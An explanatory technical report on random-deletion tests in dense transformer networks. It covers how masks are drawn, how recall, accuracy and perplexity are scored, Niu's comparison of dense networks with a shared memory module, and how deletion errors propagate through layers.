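# Random parameter deletion as a test of learned knowledge in dense networks

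## What is a random-deletion test?

A random-deletion test measures how well a trained neural network still works after a researcher sets randomly chosen parameters to zero. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A language model has millions or billions of them, and their values hold whatever it learned from its training text. The researcher deletes, say, a tenth of the parameters and, without retraining the network, tests it on the same questions as before. If accuracy falls from 99% to 60%, the deletion has reduced it by 39 percentage points, though this drop is much harder to interpret than to measure.

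This report covers dense networks, which use all their weights for every input. Many large models now use a mixture of experts instead, which routes each input to a few selected parts of the network and leaves the rest idle.

### The parts of a dense transformer

Today's language models are built on the transformer architecture. A transformer receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2, a small 2019 OpenAI model still used in much of this research, the list has 768 entries. This vector is the starting value of a running total at each token position, to which every part of the network adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. The stream does no computing itself, but carries the outputs of earlier parts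 to later ones.

A layer, or block, consists of an attention part followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the content of the stream as a plain sum:

```
stream after layer L = token vector
                     + attention outputs of layers 1 to L
                     + MLP outputs of layers 1 to L
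```

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the network's answer.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how strongly one position draws on another, the value matrix determines what the head copies, and the output matrix adds the result to the residual stream. GPT-2 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total.

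The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector *h* by a matrix *W*₁, applies a nonlinear function σ, and multiplies by a second matrix *W*₂:

```
MLP output = W₂ · σ(W₁ · h + b₁) + b₂
```

The *b* terms are constants that are also learned during training. Each entry of the list between the two matrices is a neuron, and its value for a given input is its activation. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has entries, or 3,072 per layer in GPT-2. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats both heads and neurons as units that each add their own term to the stream. A weight is a smaller unit than either, since it is a single entry in one of the matrices and has no output of its own.

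Each neuron in GPT-2 has 768 incoming and 768 outgoing weights, or 1,536 in total, while each attention head has about 197,000. The MLPs contain two thirds of the roughly 85 million weights in the transformer blocks, so deleting 30% of the neurons removes about twice as many weights as deleting 30% of the heads.

### How to score what a network knows

Exact-match recall is the strictest common score. The researcher gives the model the beginning of a fact and counts its answer as correct only if it matches the stored ending. In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, Niu (2026) trained small transformers on an invented world of about 40,000 facts, each linking an entity and a relation to another entity, and tested 4,000 of them. A model's atomic recall is the share of single facts it answers correctly. The vocabulary has 2,202 words, so a blind guess is right about 0.05% of the time. Niu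 also asked two-hop questions, which require chaining two stored facts, such as the birthplace of the author of a certain book. Niu scored these only against the entities that could be answers, which raises chance to about 0.4%. That score would be nearly nine times chance on the single facts, but no better than guessing on the two-hop questions.

In a multiple-choice test, chance accuracy is one divided by the number of options. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports a drop to near chance, though from targeted rather than random deletion. Zeroing a very small set of exceptionally influential weights in OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, reduced its accuracy on the school-science questions of ARC-Easy from 60.6% to 27.0%. Most of those questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%.

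Perplexity measures how well the model predicts ordinary text, so it requires no questions. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model assigns to each actual next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens, and a model that assigns equal probability to every token in its vocabulary has a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size. A model that confidently predicts wrong tokens has a higher perplexity still, with no upper limit. The same deletion in OLMo-1B raised perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951. Perplexity covers grammar, style and facts together, so a rise alone does not show that the model lost facts.

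Accuracy can also fall below chance. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, deleted random neurons from GPT-2 and gave it sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom handed the keys to", where the right continuation is the name that occurs once. Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the right name scores higher than the wrong one, so random guessing would give 50%. The score gap is how much higher the right name scores on average. They measured perplexity on a separate set of simple stories.

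| Neurons deleted | Accuracy | Score gap | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 2.942 | 11.54 |
| 30% | 35.6% | −0.896 | 102.09 |
| 50% | 38.2% | −0.502 | 300.49 |
| 70% | 47.9% | −0.038 | 1,126 |

Accuracy rises between 30% and 70% deletion, but the other columns show that the network does not recover. At 30% it scored the wrong name above the right one. By 70% it scored the two almost equally, and its predictions of ordinary text were far worse. These results come from one small model and one random seed, and the task tests the use of a sentence's context more than stored facts. But accuracy can mislead in other tests too. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends a continuous score because right-or-wrong accuracy loses information near the ends of its range.

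### The procedure, step by step

The researcher first chooses a pool, the parameters that are eligible for deletion. Niu's pool was the parameters of the transformer blocks. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, also left out the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores, and their pool still held about 99% of all parameters. Those matrices can be a much larger share of a small model, so a figure such as "20% deleted" is unclear unless the pool is stated.

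Next comes the unit. Deleting single weights scatters the damage thinly over many neurons and heads. Deleting whole neurons or heads concentrates it. To remove a neuron, Faumi and Sumanathilaka zeroed all the weights leading into it and all those leading out; for a head, they zeroed its query, key, value and output weights. (Some researchers leave the weights alone and overwrite a unit's activation while the network runs, with zero or with an average value, because, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, zero is an arbitrary replacement.)

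When a network has few enough units, researchers can delete each one in turn instead of choosing at random. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe how an earlier team removed each of the 144 heads of BERT, a language model from Google, one at a time and found that most contributed little. But nobody can test every combination of heads, let alone every combination of 85 million weights, so researchers fix the share of units to delete and choose which ones at random.

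One random draw gives one mask, the list of which parameters stay and which go. Written as a grid of ones and zeros, the mask multiplies the weights entry by entry. Here is a matrix of 16 weights with a quarter of the entries deleted:

```
    weights               mask              after deletion

  2  -1   3   1        1  1  0  1          2  -1   0   1
  1   4  -2   2        0  1  1  0          0   4  -2   0
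 -3   1   2  -1        1  1  1  1         -3   1   2  -1
  2  -2   1   3        1  0  1  1          2   0   1   3
```

For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), each output is the sum of a row. The deletion changes the outputs from 5, 5, −1 and 4 to 2, 2, −1 and 6. The last output grew because the deleted entry in its row was negative. For the input (1, 0, 0, 0), only the first column counts, and the same deletion changes a single output, from 1 to 0. The same deletion can therefore have a large effect for one input and a slight effect for another. The effect depends just as much on whether weights are deleted individually or in larger units. Deleting one whole row, which is also a quarter of the weights, would have set one output to zero for every input and left the other three unchanged.

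There are 1,820 ways to delete four entries out of 16, and a different draw would have given different outputs. The researcher therefore evaluates the damaged network, restores the original weights, and repeats the test with new masks. The description of the test should also include how the draw is made, because deleting 30% of the neurons from each layer guarantees that every layer loses some, whereas drawing from the whole network lets the losses vary between layers.

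Repeating the test with new masks shows only how much the result varies with which parameters are deleted. A network's tolerance may also depend on accidents of its training, such as its random starting weights, and measuring this requires separately trained checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights). Niu used three masks on each of three checkpoints, which gives nine measurements at each share of parameters deleted, but from only three networks. Even a hundred masks on one checkpoint would not show how much tolerance differs between checkpoints. Faumi and Sumanathilaka used a single seed, so they measured neither kind of variation.

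### Three jobs for one test

The simplest use of a random-deletion test is to describe one network. The researcher randomly deletes different fractions of the network's parameters and plots the score against the fraction deleted, which gives a sensitivity curve. To treat the curve as a property of the network, the researcher must infer that its shape comes from the network and would be much the same with other masks and another reasonable score. Comparing the curves of two networks also requires assuming that deleting the same fraction of parameters is an equally strong intervention in both.

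Random deletion also serves as a control for targeted deletion, in which a researcher zeroes parameters thought to serve a particular function. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), the targeted weights had high importance scores for producing harmful answers. The control deleted the same number of weights from each part of the network, with the same distribution of weight sizes, over three random draws. The targeted deletion sharply reduced harmful answers, while the control had almost no effect on harmful answers or general ability. If the two deletions match in everything else that affects the score, the difference in outcome comes from the choice of weights. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) asks the same underlying question about a vision model, namely how much of an effect any disturbance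 of the same size in the same place would have produced.

The most ambitious use of random deletion is to stand in for a network with less capacity, meaning less room to store facts. Training a network with 20% fewer parameters to see how many facts it holds takes time and money, while zeroing 20% of an existing network's parameters takes seconds. This shortcut assumes that the damaged network behaves as the smaller one would have after full training, so that the drop in recall measures the loss of capacity. Niu compared random deletion in a dense network with the removal of a memory module, and classed the dense result as a sensitivity check, not a capacity control.

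An author can use the same table of results in all three ways, so readers can't tell from the numbers alone which inference the author is relying on.

### Pruning, dropout and noise

Engineers also set weights to zero to make models more efficient. According to *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), this pruning reduces the memory a model needs and, with suitable hardware or software, speeds it up. Pruning changes the matrix in the same way as random deletion, but the engineer picks weights whose removal should do little harm. Sun and colleagues multiply each weight's absolute size by the typical strength of its input and remove the weights with the lowest scores. When they removed half the weights without retraining, mean accuracy over seven tasks fell from 59.99% to 54.21% in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a 2023 model from Meta, but only from 66.97% to 66.67% in the 65-billion-parameter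 version. Ranking by size alone left the smaller model at 46.94%. These results show how much accuracy a careful choice of weights can preserve, but not that a network would survive losing a random half. Similarly, the collapse of OLMo-1B after losing a few chosen weights does not show that it would fail after losing a few random ones.

Random deletion removes parameters from a network that has finished training, so the network has no chance to adjust. This differs from dropout, which is used during training. At each training step, dropout switches off a new random set of activations, and the network's weights adjust to their absence. All activations are switched back on when training ends.

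Adding noise changes every weight a little, by an amount the researcher sets. Deletion sets the chosen weights to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so the size of the disturbance depends on the values of the deleted weights. On average, the total squared change equals the share of weights deleted times the sum of all the squared weights. In the 4-by-4 matrix above, that sum is 73, so deleting a quarter of the weights removes 18.25 on average, and the mask shown removed 18. A researcher could add noise with the same total, but it would be spread over all 16 entries instead of four.

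## What happened when random deletion was compared with removing a memory module?

Niu deleted weights at random from a dense network, and deleted parts of the memory from another network built with a separate memory module. The dense network's accuracy on single facts fell from almost 100% to 19% after it lost 14.4 million weights. The other network lost about 16 million memory weights and still answered 98% of single facts correctly, though its accuracy on two-hop questions fell to 26%. These results don't establish that the two networks store knowledge differently, because the deletions differed in much more than the network they were applied to. Niu did not treat the dense result as evidence about storage.

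### The facts and the questions

Both networks learned the 40,000 invented facts described earlier. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) designed the task in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, and Niu used their version with 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity is the subject of 20 facts with random relations and answers. No fact can be inferred from the others, so a network can answer correctly only if it has stored the fact or guesses luckily.

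Wang and colleagues illustrate a two-hop question with the facts that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. The network is asked when Barack's wife was born. The question doesn't include the name Michelle, which they call the bridge, and the network has to answer 1964 without writing out any intermediate step.

A network could memorise the answer to each two-hop question as if it were one more fact. Wang and colleagues therefore set aside 2,000 of the 40,000 facts (5%). The training data contain these facts on their own but never as part of a two-hop question. Each test question chains two of them. There are about 2,000 test questions, because each entity has on average one set-aside fact among its 20. The other 38,000 facts appear in two-hop questions during training. Niu used 12.6 of these training questions per fact, or nearly half a million. Unless stated otherwise,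 "two-hop accuracy" below means accuracy on the questions built from set-aside facts.

### Four networks

Niu trained four kinds of network, each from five random starts. The dense network has 12 layers and a residual stream as wide as GPT-2's. The looped network has only three layers but applies them four times, so anything stored in those layers is available on every pass. Each design also has a version with a shared memory. Niu damaged the memory in the looped version, which is called LMC, for "loop-memory coupling".

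In LMC, the memory reads the stream after each of the first three passes and adds its output. Leaving out normalisation, the calculation is:

```
passes 1 to 3:   next stream  = layers(stream) + memory(layers(stream))
pass 4:          final stream = layers(stream)
```

The memory consists of 128 experts, each a small MLP with 320 neurons. A router scores the experts for the current stream vector, selects two and mixes their outputs. The network reads from the same experts all three times, so it can retrieve one fact after the first pass and a second fact after the next. Each expert has two matrices of 768 by 320 weights, which gives the memory about 63 million weights, compared with 21 million in the three layers.

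| Network | Layers | Shared memory | Checkpoints that learned two-hop questions | Training steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 12 | No | 0 of 5 | Never learned |
| Looped | 3, applied 4 times | No | 5 of 5 | 230,000–245,000 |
| Dense with memory | 12 | Yes | 5 of 5 | 60,000–85,000 |
| LMC | 3, applied 4 times | Yes | 5 of 5 | 45,000–65,000 |

Niu counted a network as having learned when its two-hop accuracy passed 10%, about 25 times chance. The pattern suggests that a network needs a way to use the same stored facts more than once. It can do this by looping or by reading a memory repeatedly, but the dense network has no loop and no such memory.

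### Damaging the memory

Niu damaged LMC's memory in three ways: switching off every expert, disabling the router, and deleting a chosen share of the store. Switching off the experts removes everything the memory adds to the stream. Disabling the router leaves the experts in place but removes the means of selecting the right one. Both of these methods are all-or-nothing, so only partial deletion can show whether one ability fails before another as the damage grows.

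Before any deletion, LMC's two-hop accuracy was 80.7%. With 25% of the store deleted, it was 52.4%, while atomic recall was still 99.7%. With 50% deleted, recall was 79.1% and two-hop accuracy only 2.0%. The network could therefore recall nearly every single fact at a point where it had lost about a third of its two-hop accuracy. (Whether this means that the two abilities depend on separate stores is a question for a later section.)

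In a separate test, Niu looked for the expert that mattered most to each fact, using about 100 facts per checkpoint that the network answered correctly with at least 90% confidence. One expert usually had 93% to 98% of the routing weight. Niu then suppressed that expert, either only at the first reading or on every pass, and compared the effect with two controls.

| What was suppressed | Mean recall | Range over five checkpoints |
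|---|---|---|
| The fact's main expert, first reading only | 80.8% | 38.0–93.9% |
| The fact's main expert, every pass | 16.9% | 2.0–46.0% |
| A different expert | 100% | 100% |
| A random site outside the memory | 98.8% | 98.0–100% |

The large drop in the second row shows that these facts depend heavily on particular experts. In the first row, where the expert is missing only once, the network can often recover at a later reading, although one checkpoint fell to 38%.

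The controls are a weaker test than they appear. The router selects only two of the 128 experts at each reading, and the second has only a few percent of the routing weight. Suppressing an expert that the router does not select cannot change recall, whatever that expert contains. The perfect score after suppressing a different expert therefore confirms that the router concentrates each fact's retrieval in one place, but it does not show that the network would withstand an equally large disturbance elsewhere.

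The suppression results are also hard to reconcile with the partial deletion. If Niu had deleted a random quarter of the experts, and the facts depending on them had suffered as badly as in the suppression test, three quarters of the facts would be unharmed and the network would answer 16.9% of the rest. Recall would then be about 79%, but the measured figure was 99.7%. The partial deletion must therefore have done less harm to each fact than suppression did. It may have fallen on experts that the network rarely uses or removed only parts of experts, or the router may have been able to choose a substitute. Deleting 25% does not mean that 25% of the facts lost their main expert.

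### Does the network reread the same facts?

Niu gives more direct evidence that LMC uses one store for both kinds of question. For every fact tested, the main expert was the same whether the question asked for the fact alone or needed it as the second step of a two-hop question. Niu also replaced the bridge information in one two-hop question with that from another with the same second relation. If the network looks up the second fact from the bridge, the answer should change to match the inserted bridge. It did in 92% to 99.5% of cases, depending on the checkpoint. A network that had memorised whole two-hop answers would not be expected to change its answer this way.

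Niu then edited facts instead of removing them. In LMC, the edit changed one row of weights in the fact's main expert to make the network give a new answer to the single-fact question. Niu kept only the cases where this worked and checked whether the two-hop answers changed to agree with the new fact. On average, 86% did in LMC, 81% in the dense network with memory, 13% in the looped network without memory, and 1.4% in the plain dense network.

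Every edit in the networks without memory succeeded on the single-fact question, so failed edits do not explain this gap. The edits in LMC changed only about 1.5% of the answers to unrelated single facts. But the edits had to be made in different places. The networks without memory had no expert to edit, so Niu changed columns of an MLP's output matrix. The 128 small experts also made facts easier to target. With 13 larger experts, 78% of LMC's two-hop answers followed the edit, and the direct edit succeeded in 84% of cases.

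The edit test used two-hop questions built from the 38,000 facts that appear in such questions during training, because the dense network cannot answer two-hop questions built from other facts. It shows that LMC reuses an edited fact, while the dense network mostly does not. The test did not measure how much of the dense network a researcher would have to delete to remove a fact.

### Random deletion in the dense network

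For the dense network, the table gives the mean and standard deviation of atomic recall over Niu's nine measurements (three masks on each of three checkpoints). The second column gives the share Niu reports, calculated from a total of 64 million. The third gives the share calculated from the number of weights in the dense network's blocks, 12 × 12 × 768², or about 85 million.

| Weights deleted | Share of 64 million | Share of block weights | Mean recall | Standard deviation |
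|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 99.85% | 0.00 points |
| 3.2 million | 5.0% | 3.8% | 99.5% | 0.2 |
| 6.4 million | 10.0% | 7.5% | 96.1% | 4.2 |
| 8.0 million | 12.5% | 9.4% | 89.4% | 11.0 |
| 9.6 million | 15.0% | 11.3% | 77.7% | 20.2 |
| 11.2 million | 17.5% | 13.2% | 59.3% | 28.0 |
| 12.8 million | 20.0% | 15.1% | 37.2% | 25.6 |
| 14.4 million | 22.5% | 17.0% | 19.4% | 18.6 |

Deleting the first 3.2 million parameters lowered recall by less than half a percentage point. Between 8.0 and 14.4 million deletions, the network went from answering nine in ten facts to answering one in five. Recall follows a sensitivity curve with a plateau and then a cliff, and a later section explains that shape.

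Recall after deletion varied widely between checkpoints. After 14.4 million deletions, one checkpoint recalled 1.5% of the facts, another 13.5% and the third 43.2%, although their scores before deletion were nearly identical. Differences between checkpoints account for at least 88% of the variance in the nine measurements, and differences between masks on the same checkpoint account for the rest. With only three checkpoints, the mean of 19.4% is a poor predictor of how much a fourth would recall.

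### Why Niu called it a sensitivity check

Niu concluded that the dense deletion is a sensitivity check, not a capacity control, so it is not evidence for or against a separate storage module. The remaining weights still have values suited to the complete network. Atomic recall can't distinguish between a lost fact and a network that can no longer carry out the calculation that retrieves it, because it counts both as the same error.

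Niu describes the result as an upper bound. This makes sense if a smaller network trained from scratch would perform at least as well as a larger one with parameters deleted. The drop caused by having fewer weights could then be no larger than the drop after deletion, and might be far smaller.

The looped network's results suggest that the facts can be stored in far fewer weights. Its three layers contain about 21 million weights, a quarter of the number in the dense network's blocks, yet all five checkpoints learned to answer two-hop questions. After the largest deletion, the dense network still had about 70 million block weights but recalled fewer than one fact in five. The comparison is imperfect because the looped network reuses its weights, and because meeting the 10% threshold does not show that it had learned all 40,000 facts.

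Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, using a graph of the same size. They trained a four-layer network that applies its layers four times. It reached nearly perfect accuracy on new two-hop questions built from the 95% of facts it had chained during training, and only later learned to chain the set-aside facts. Both results make it unlikely that the dense network failed simply because 70 million weights are too few for 40,000 facts.

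### Comparing the two deletions

The appendix that reports the dense curve compares it with a deletion of 15.99 million weights from the memory experts, after which atomic recall was 98.4%. Niu describes the two deletions as having matched budgets, and the numbers of weights removed do match approximately. The share removed is less clear, because the table's total of 64 million is close to the size of the memory, not the size of the dense network's blocks. Reading "22.5%" as a share of the dense network overstates the damage it survived, since the true share is about 17%.

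Correcting the denominator does not by itself make the comparison unfair. LMC has about 86 million weights across its layers, memory and vocabulary matrix, so the 15.99 million deleted from its memory are about 19% of the network, slightly more than the share the dense network lost. The gap is wider by another measure, since LMC lost a quarter of its memory and the dense network lost a sixth of its blocks. None of these shares measures how many of the deleted weights the network needs to answer a given question.

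The location of the damage matters more. The memory deletion left all the attention heads and MLPs in LMC's three layers intact, so LMC could still process the question and its remaining experts still received normal inputs. Randomly deleting 14.4 million parameters from the dense network removes on average about 4.8 million attention weights and 9.6 million MLP weights. These losses occur in all 12 layers and affect every question.

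LMC is also less exposed to a partial loss of memory. Each reading uses only two experts, which together contain just under 1 million weights, so deleting an expert that the router would not have chosen does not affect that reading. The damaged LMC's recall may therefore be high because most of its memory is idle for any one question. For a fairer comparison, a researcher could use the dense network with memory and delete equal numbers of weights from its 12 layers and from its experts. Both deletions would then be tested on the same trained network and the same questions.

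### The missing two-hop result

For LMC, two-hop accuracy fell much earlier than recall. Niu's dense network cannot provide a comparison, because its two-hop accuracy was already near chance before any deletion and had little room to fall.

Wang and colleagues had found the same failure in an eight-layer dense network. They trained it for 2 million steps, and it never began to answer two-hop questions about set-aside facts. They traced which intermediate values affected the answer and found that the lower layers retrieve the first fact and the upper layers retrieve the second. Each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers can retrieve a fact only if they store their own copy. Training favors making this copy only for facts that appear as the second step of a training question, and the set-aside facts never appear there.

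This explanation fits what Kohli and colleagues saw inside an ordinary eight-layer network. They converted the stream into token scores part-way through the calculation to see which answer scored highest at that point. On questions about set-aside facts, the network often found the bridge but not the final answer. When they applied four layers twice, which gives the same depth, the network learned to answer such questions.

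The dense network can answer two-hop questions about the 38,000 other facts, so a researcher could measure how random deletion affects those answers, but the result would be ambiguous. Niu's edits to single facts almost never changed the dense network's two-hop answers to match, which suggests that it may have memorised many of those answers whole. If so, a fall in accuracy would show that deletion had removed more memorised items, but not whether it had affected chaining.

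But a dense network can learn to chain set-aside facts if the training data change. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, trained an eight-layer dense network and also showed it every fact with a placeholder token, which moved the fact to the position it would occupy as the second step of a two-hop question. The set-aside facts still never appeared in a two-hop question during training. In their main experiment, with 200 entities and about 4,000 facts, accuracy on two-hop questions about set-aside facts rose from near zero to 100%.

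The network failed to chain the set-aside facts when Venuto and Venuto used the extra format only for those facts, and also when they removed all two-hop questions from training. The network apparently had to learn chaining from the ordinary facts and then connect the set-aside facts to it through the shared format.

A researcher could make the missing comparison by deleting weights at random from a network trained this way and checking whether two-hop accuracy falls before recall, as it did in LMC. If so, the early loss of two-hop accuracy would not be unique to networks with a separate memory. The two networks would still retrieve the second fact differently, since LMC returns to the same expert, whereas a dense network, according to Wang and colleagues, uses another copy in its upper layers.

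### Two figures for a similar deletion

The size of the drop in LMC's two-hop accuracy is uncertain. The main text of Niu's paper reports 52.4% after a quarter of the memory was deleted, while the appendix reports 26.06% after 15.99 million expert weights were deleted. A quarter of the 128-expert memory is about 15.7 million weights, so the two deletions were almost the same size, but the first accuracy is twice the second. Recall also differs slightly, at 99.7% and 98.4%. The paper does not explain the difference.

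The figures may come from different versions of LMC. Niu also trained versions with 13 larger experts, and the memory in one of these, trained on web text, has about 64 million weights. A quarter of that is 16.0 million, which is closer to the number in the appendix than 15.7 million is. The appendix may therefore have used a 13-expert memory, but Niu does not say so. Deleting a different selection of weights could also have changed the result. Two-hop accuracy falls much further than recall in both sets of figures, but the uncertainty matters for any precise claim about how much memory a network can lose before it stops chaining facts.

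These results come from a preprint by one author, who works at the Chinese technology company Kuaishou. The networks are small, and their training data contains no grammar, no synonyms and no facts that support one another. In ordinary text, a network can often work out a missing fact from related ones, which could make recall more robust than it is here, but many kinds of structure also compete for the same weights, which could make it less robust. Niu also tested language modelling on web text, where LMC reached a perplexity of 21.73, close to the 21.19 of a dense network of similar size. The design can therefore model ordinary text about as well, but the test does not show where such a network would keep its facts or how many it would lose after a random deletion.

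## Why does deleting random weights disturb computations that all facts share?

Each output of a matrix is a sum of hundreds or thousands of products, and random deletion removes some products from nearly every sum. A dense network uses the same matrices to answer every question, so the deletion disturbs the retrieval of every fact, including facts that the network still recalls correctly. The harm depends mostly on how much the products cancel one another and on how later layers change the error. In some models, it also depends on whether the deletion happens to remove any of a handful of weights that matter more than millions of others.

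### The error in one output

Take a single output *y*, with weights *w* and inputs *x*:

```
y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ
```

Suppose a researcher deletes each weight independently with probability *p*. Each product then survives with probability 1 − *p*. Its average contribution shrinks by that factor, and it adds a variance of *p*(1 − *p*) times its own square. Summing over all the products gives:

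```
mean of damaged y     = (1 − p) · y
variance of damaged y = p(1 − p) · S,   where S = (w₁x₁)² + ... + (wₙxₙ)²
```

Dividing the damaged output by 1 − *p* corrects the shrinkage on average, but it also magnifies the random part of the error. The standard deviation after this correction is:

```
√(p / (1 − p)) · √S
```

Two rows of the 4-by-4 matrix shown earlier illustrate the formula. For an input of all ones, the row (2, −1, 3, 1) gives 5 and the row (−3, 1, 2, −1) gives −1. *S* is 15 for both, so at 25% deletion both have a corrected standard deviation of 2.24. That is 45% of the first row's output but more than twice the magnitude of the second's, because most of the products in the second row cancel.

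If the products in a long sum have unrelated signs, the typical size of *y* is √*S*, so the relative error is √(*p*/(1 − *p*)) regardless of the number of products. If *N* products all have the same size and sign, *y* is *N* times one product while √*S* is only √*N* times one product, so the relative error is smaller by a factor of √*N*. The table uses *N* = 768, the width of GPT-2's stream.

| Weights deleted | Relative error, mixed signs | Relative error, 768 equal products of one sign |
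|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.008 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.012 |
| 25% | 0.58 | 0.021 |

Random-deletion tests normally don't rescale to correct the shrinkage. If shrinkage counts as error, the total error for products with mixed signs is √*p*, or 0.32 at 10% deletion, and rescaling would increase it slightly. For products that agree in sign, the total is about *p*, or 0.10, and rescaling would greatly reduce it because nearly all of it is shrinkage.

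Real outputs lie between these two cases. Training adjusts weights to fit the inputs they receive, so many of a neuron's products probably have the same sign when it responds strongly, while most may cancel when it responds weakly. The same mask can therefore leave one neuron's output almost unchanged and cause an error in another that is larger than the output itself.

The formula also assumes that the inputs are undamaged, which is true only of the first matrix in the network. It assumes independent deletions, so it does not describe removing whole neurons or heads. It is a useful guide to the typical error only if no single product dominates the sum, an assumption that fails badly in some language models.

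The researcher draws the mask at random, but once it is drawn, the error is a fixed function of the input. Asking the same question again produces the same error, so repetition does not average it out.

### Through one block

In attention, deletion first affects the score for each pair of positions, which is the product of a query vector and a key vector. Deleting 10% of the weights in the query and key matrices shrinks each vector by 10% on average, and their product by 19%. Suppose one position scores 4 points higher than 50 others, which all tie. The softmax function, which turns scores into shares by taking exponentials, gives it e⁴/(e⁴ + 50), or 52% of the attention. After the deletion, its lead averages 3.24 points, which gives it a share of 34%, so the head mixes in more from the irrelevant positions. Deletion also adds random errors to the scores, which can push a wrong position to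 the top. The damaged value and output matrices then distort whatever the head copies.

In the MLP, an error's effect depends on the neuron's state. GPT-2's activation function outputs almost nothing for strongly negative inputs and passes on strongly positive inputs nearly unchanged. An error therefore disappears at a neuron that is firmly off, passes through a strongly active one, and may switch a neuron near the threshold on or off. The MLP's second matrix, which is also missing weights, then adds a new error.

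Layer normalisation rescales the stream to a standard size before each attention part and each MLP in GPT-2. This would fully undo a uniform 10% shrinkage, but deletion shrinks the parts of the stream by different amounts. The token vector keeps its full size if the vocabulary matrices are excluded from deletion, while an attention output passes through two damaged matrices and shrinks to about 81% on average. Normalisation restores the overall size of the stream but leaves the token vector with too large a share of it. It also cannot remove a random error that has changed the stream's direction.

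### From layer to layer

In a chain of matrices with weights of mixed signs and no other operations between them, each damaged matrix would compound the error from the one before. If 10% of the weights were deleted, the error would be 33% of the signal's size after one matrix, 48% after two and 159% after twelve.

The residual stream makes a transformer less fragile than that, because earlier results also reach later layers directly. If the output of each attention layer and MLP had an independent error of 33%, and these outputs pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would also have an error of about 33%. Adding the outputs therefore doesn't increase the relative error, which grows because later layers compute with inputs that are already wrong.

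Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Layer-wise Sparsity for Large Language Models Through a Theoretical Perspective*, separate these two sources of error. Treating a layer as a single matrix, they write:

```
error after a layer = deleted weights × original input
                    + remaining weights × error in the input
```

They argue from this that a larger error in one layer raises the lowest possible error in the next, and they call the accumulation "reconstruction error explosion". The proof does not fully support that name, because it relies on an inequality that fails when the remaining weights map the incoming error to zero, and because a higher minimum error does not necessarily mean a higher actual error. But their measurements do show errors growing with depth. They also deleted 70% of the weights in LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, using the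 method of Sun and colleagues. Deleting fewer weights from the early layers and more from the later ones lowered perplexity by 52.10 compared with deleting the same share from every layer. This suggests that deleting weights from early layers does more harm, although the later layers might also have had more redundant weights.

Later layers can amplify an error or partly counteract it. In *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the output of one layer of LLaMA-2-7B and followed it through the rest of the network. They set the noise at 1% of the size of the layer's output to match the disturbance from pruning. Noise added at an early layer generally grew relative to the residual stream, while noise added at a middle or late layer shrank. When they reduced the noise to 0.01%, it grew wherever they added it.

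Dilution may explain part of the shrinkage, because the stream gets larger with depth and an unchanged error becomes a smaller share of it. But dilution would shrink small and large errors alike, and the small ones grew. Jing and colleagues attribute the difference to the nonlinear steps (normalisation, softmax and activation functions), which a large disturbance affects in ways a tiny one does not. This is plausible, but the noise measurements do not isolate any one step's effect.

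They also point out that the total error still rises when every layer is damaged, because each layer adds its own. The noise they tested may be much smaller than what random deletion causes. Deleting 10% of the weights at random can disturb individual matrix outputs by around a third, and these results don't show that later layers would absorb errors of that size.

### Why every fact is exposed

Before a network can retrieve a fact, it has to process the question. In Niu's task, the network must combine an entity and a relation, so attention has to bring together information from their two positions. The same attention matrices do this for all 40,000 facts. If deletion distorts the combined vector, the MLPs receive the wrong input, and the network may answer incorrectly even where the weights that store the fact are intact. Computation-graph damage is the loss of function caused by disturbing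 calculations that many inputs share, rather than by removing particular stored content.

Stored content can also overlap. A small example shows how two facts can share every weight in a matrix. The network should answer (2, 0) to the input (1, 1), and (0, 2) to the input (1, −1):

```
                 before deletion     top-left weight deleted
matrix              1   1                 0   1
                    1  -1                 1  -1

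input (1,  1)      (2, 0)                (1, 0)
input (1, -1)      (0, 2)                (-1, 2)
```

Deleting one weight changes both answers. The correct entry is still the largest in each, so a test that only marks answers right or wrong would show no loss. If the two facts instead had separate inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the matrix had 2s on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, deleting the top-left weight would erase the first fact and leave the second unchanged.

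Large networks probably share weights more heavily than this. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents as a direction in its vectors. A stream with 768 entries can have only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, a network uses such directions to represent more features than it has dimensions, and the features interfere with one another somewhat. Each weight then contributes to many features, so deleting it disturbs all of them slightly. Because the features already interfere, the network can tolerate less additional error.

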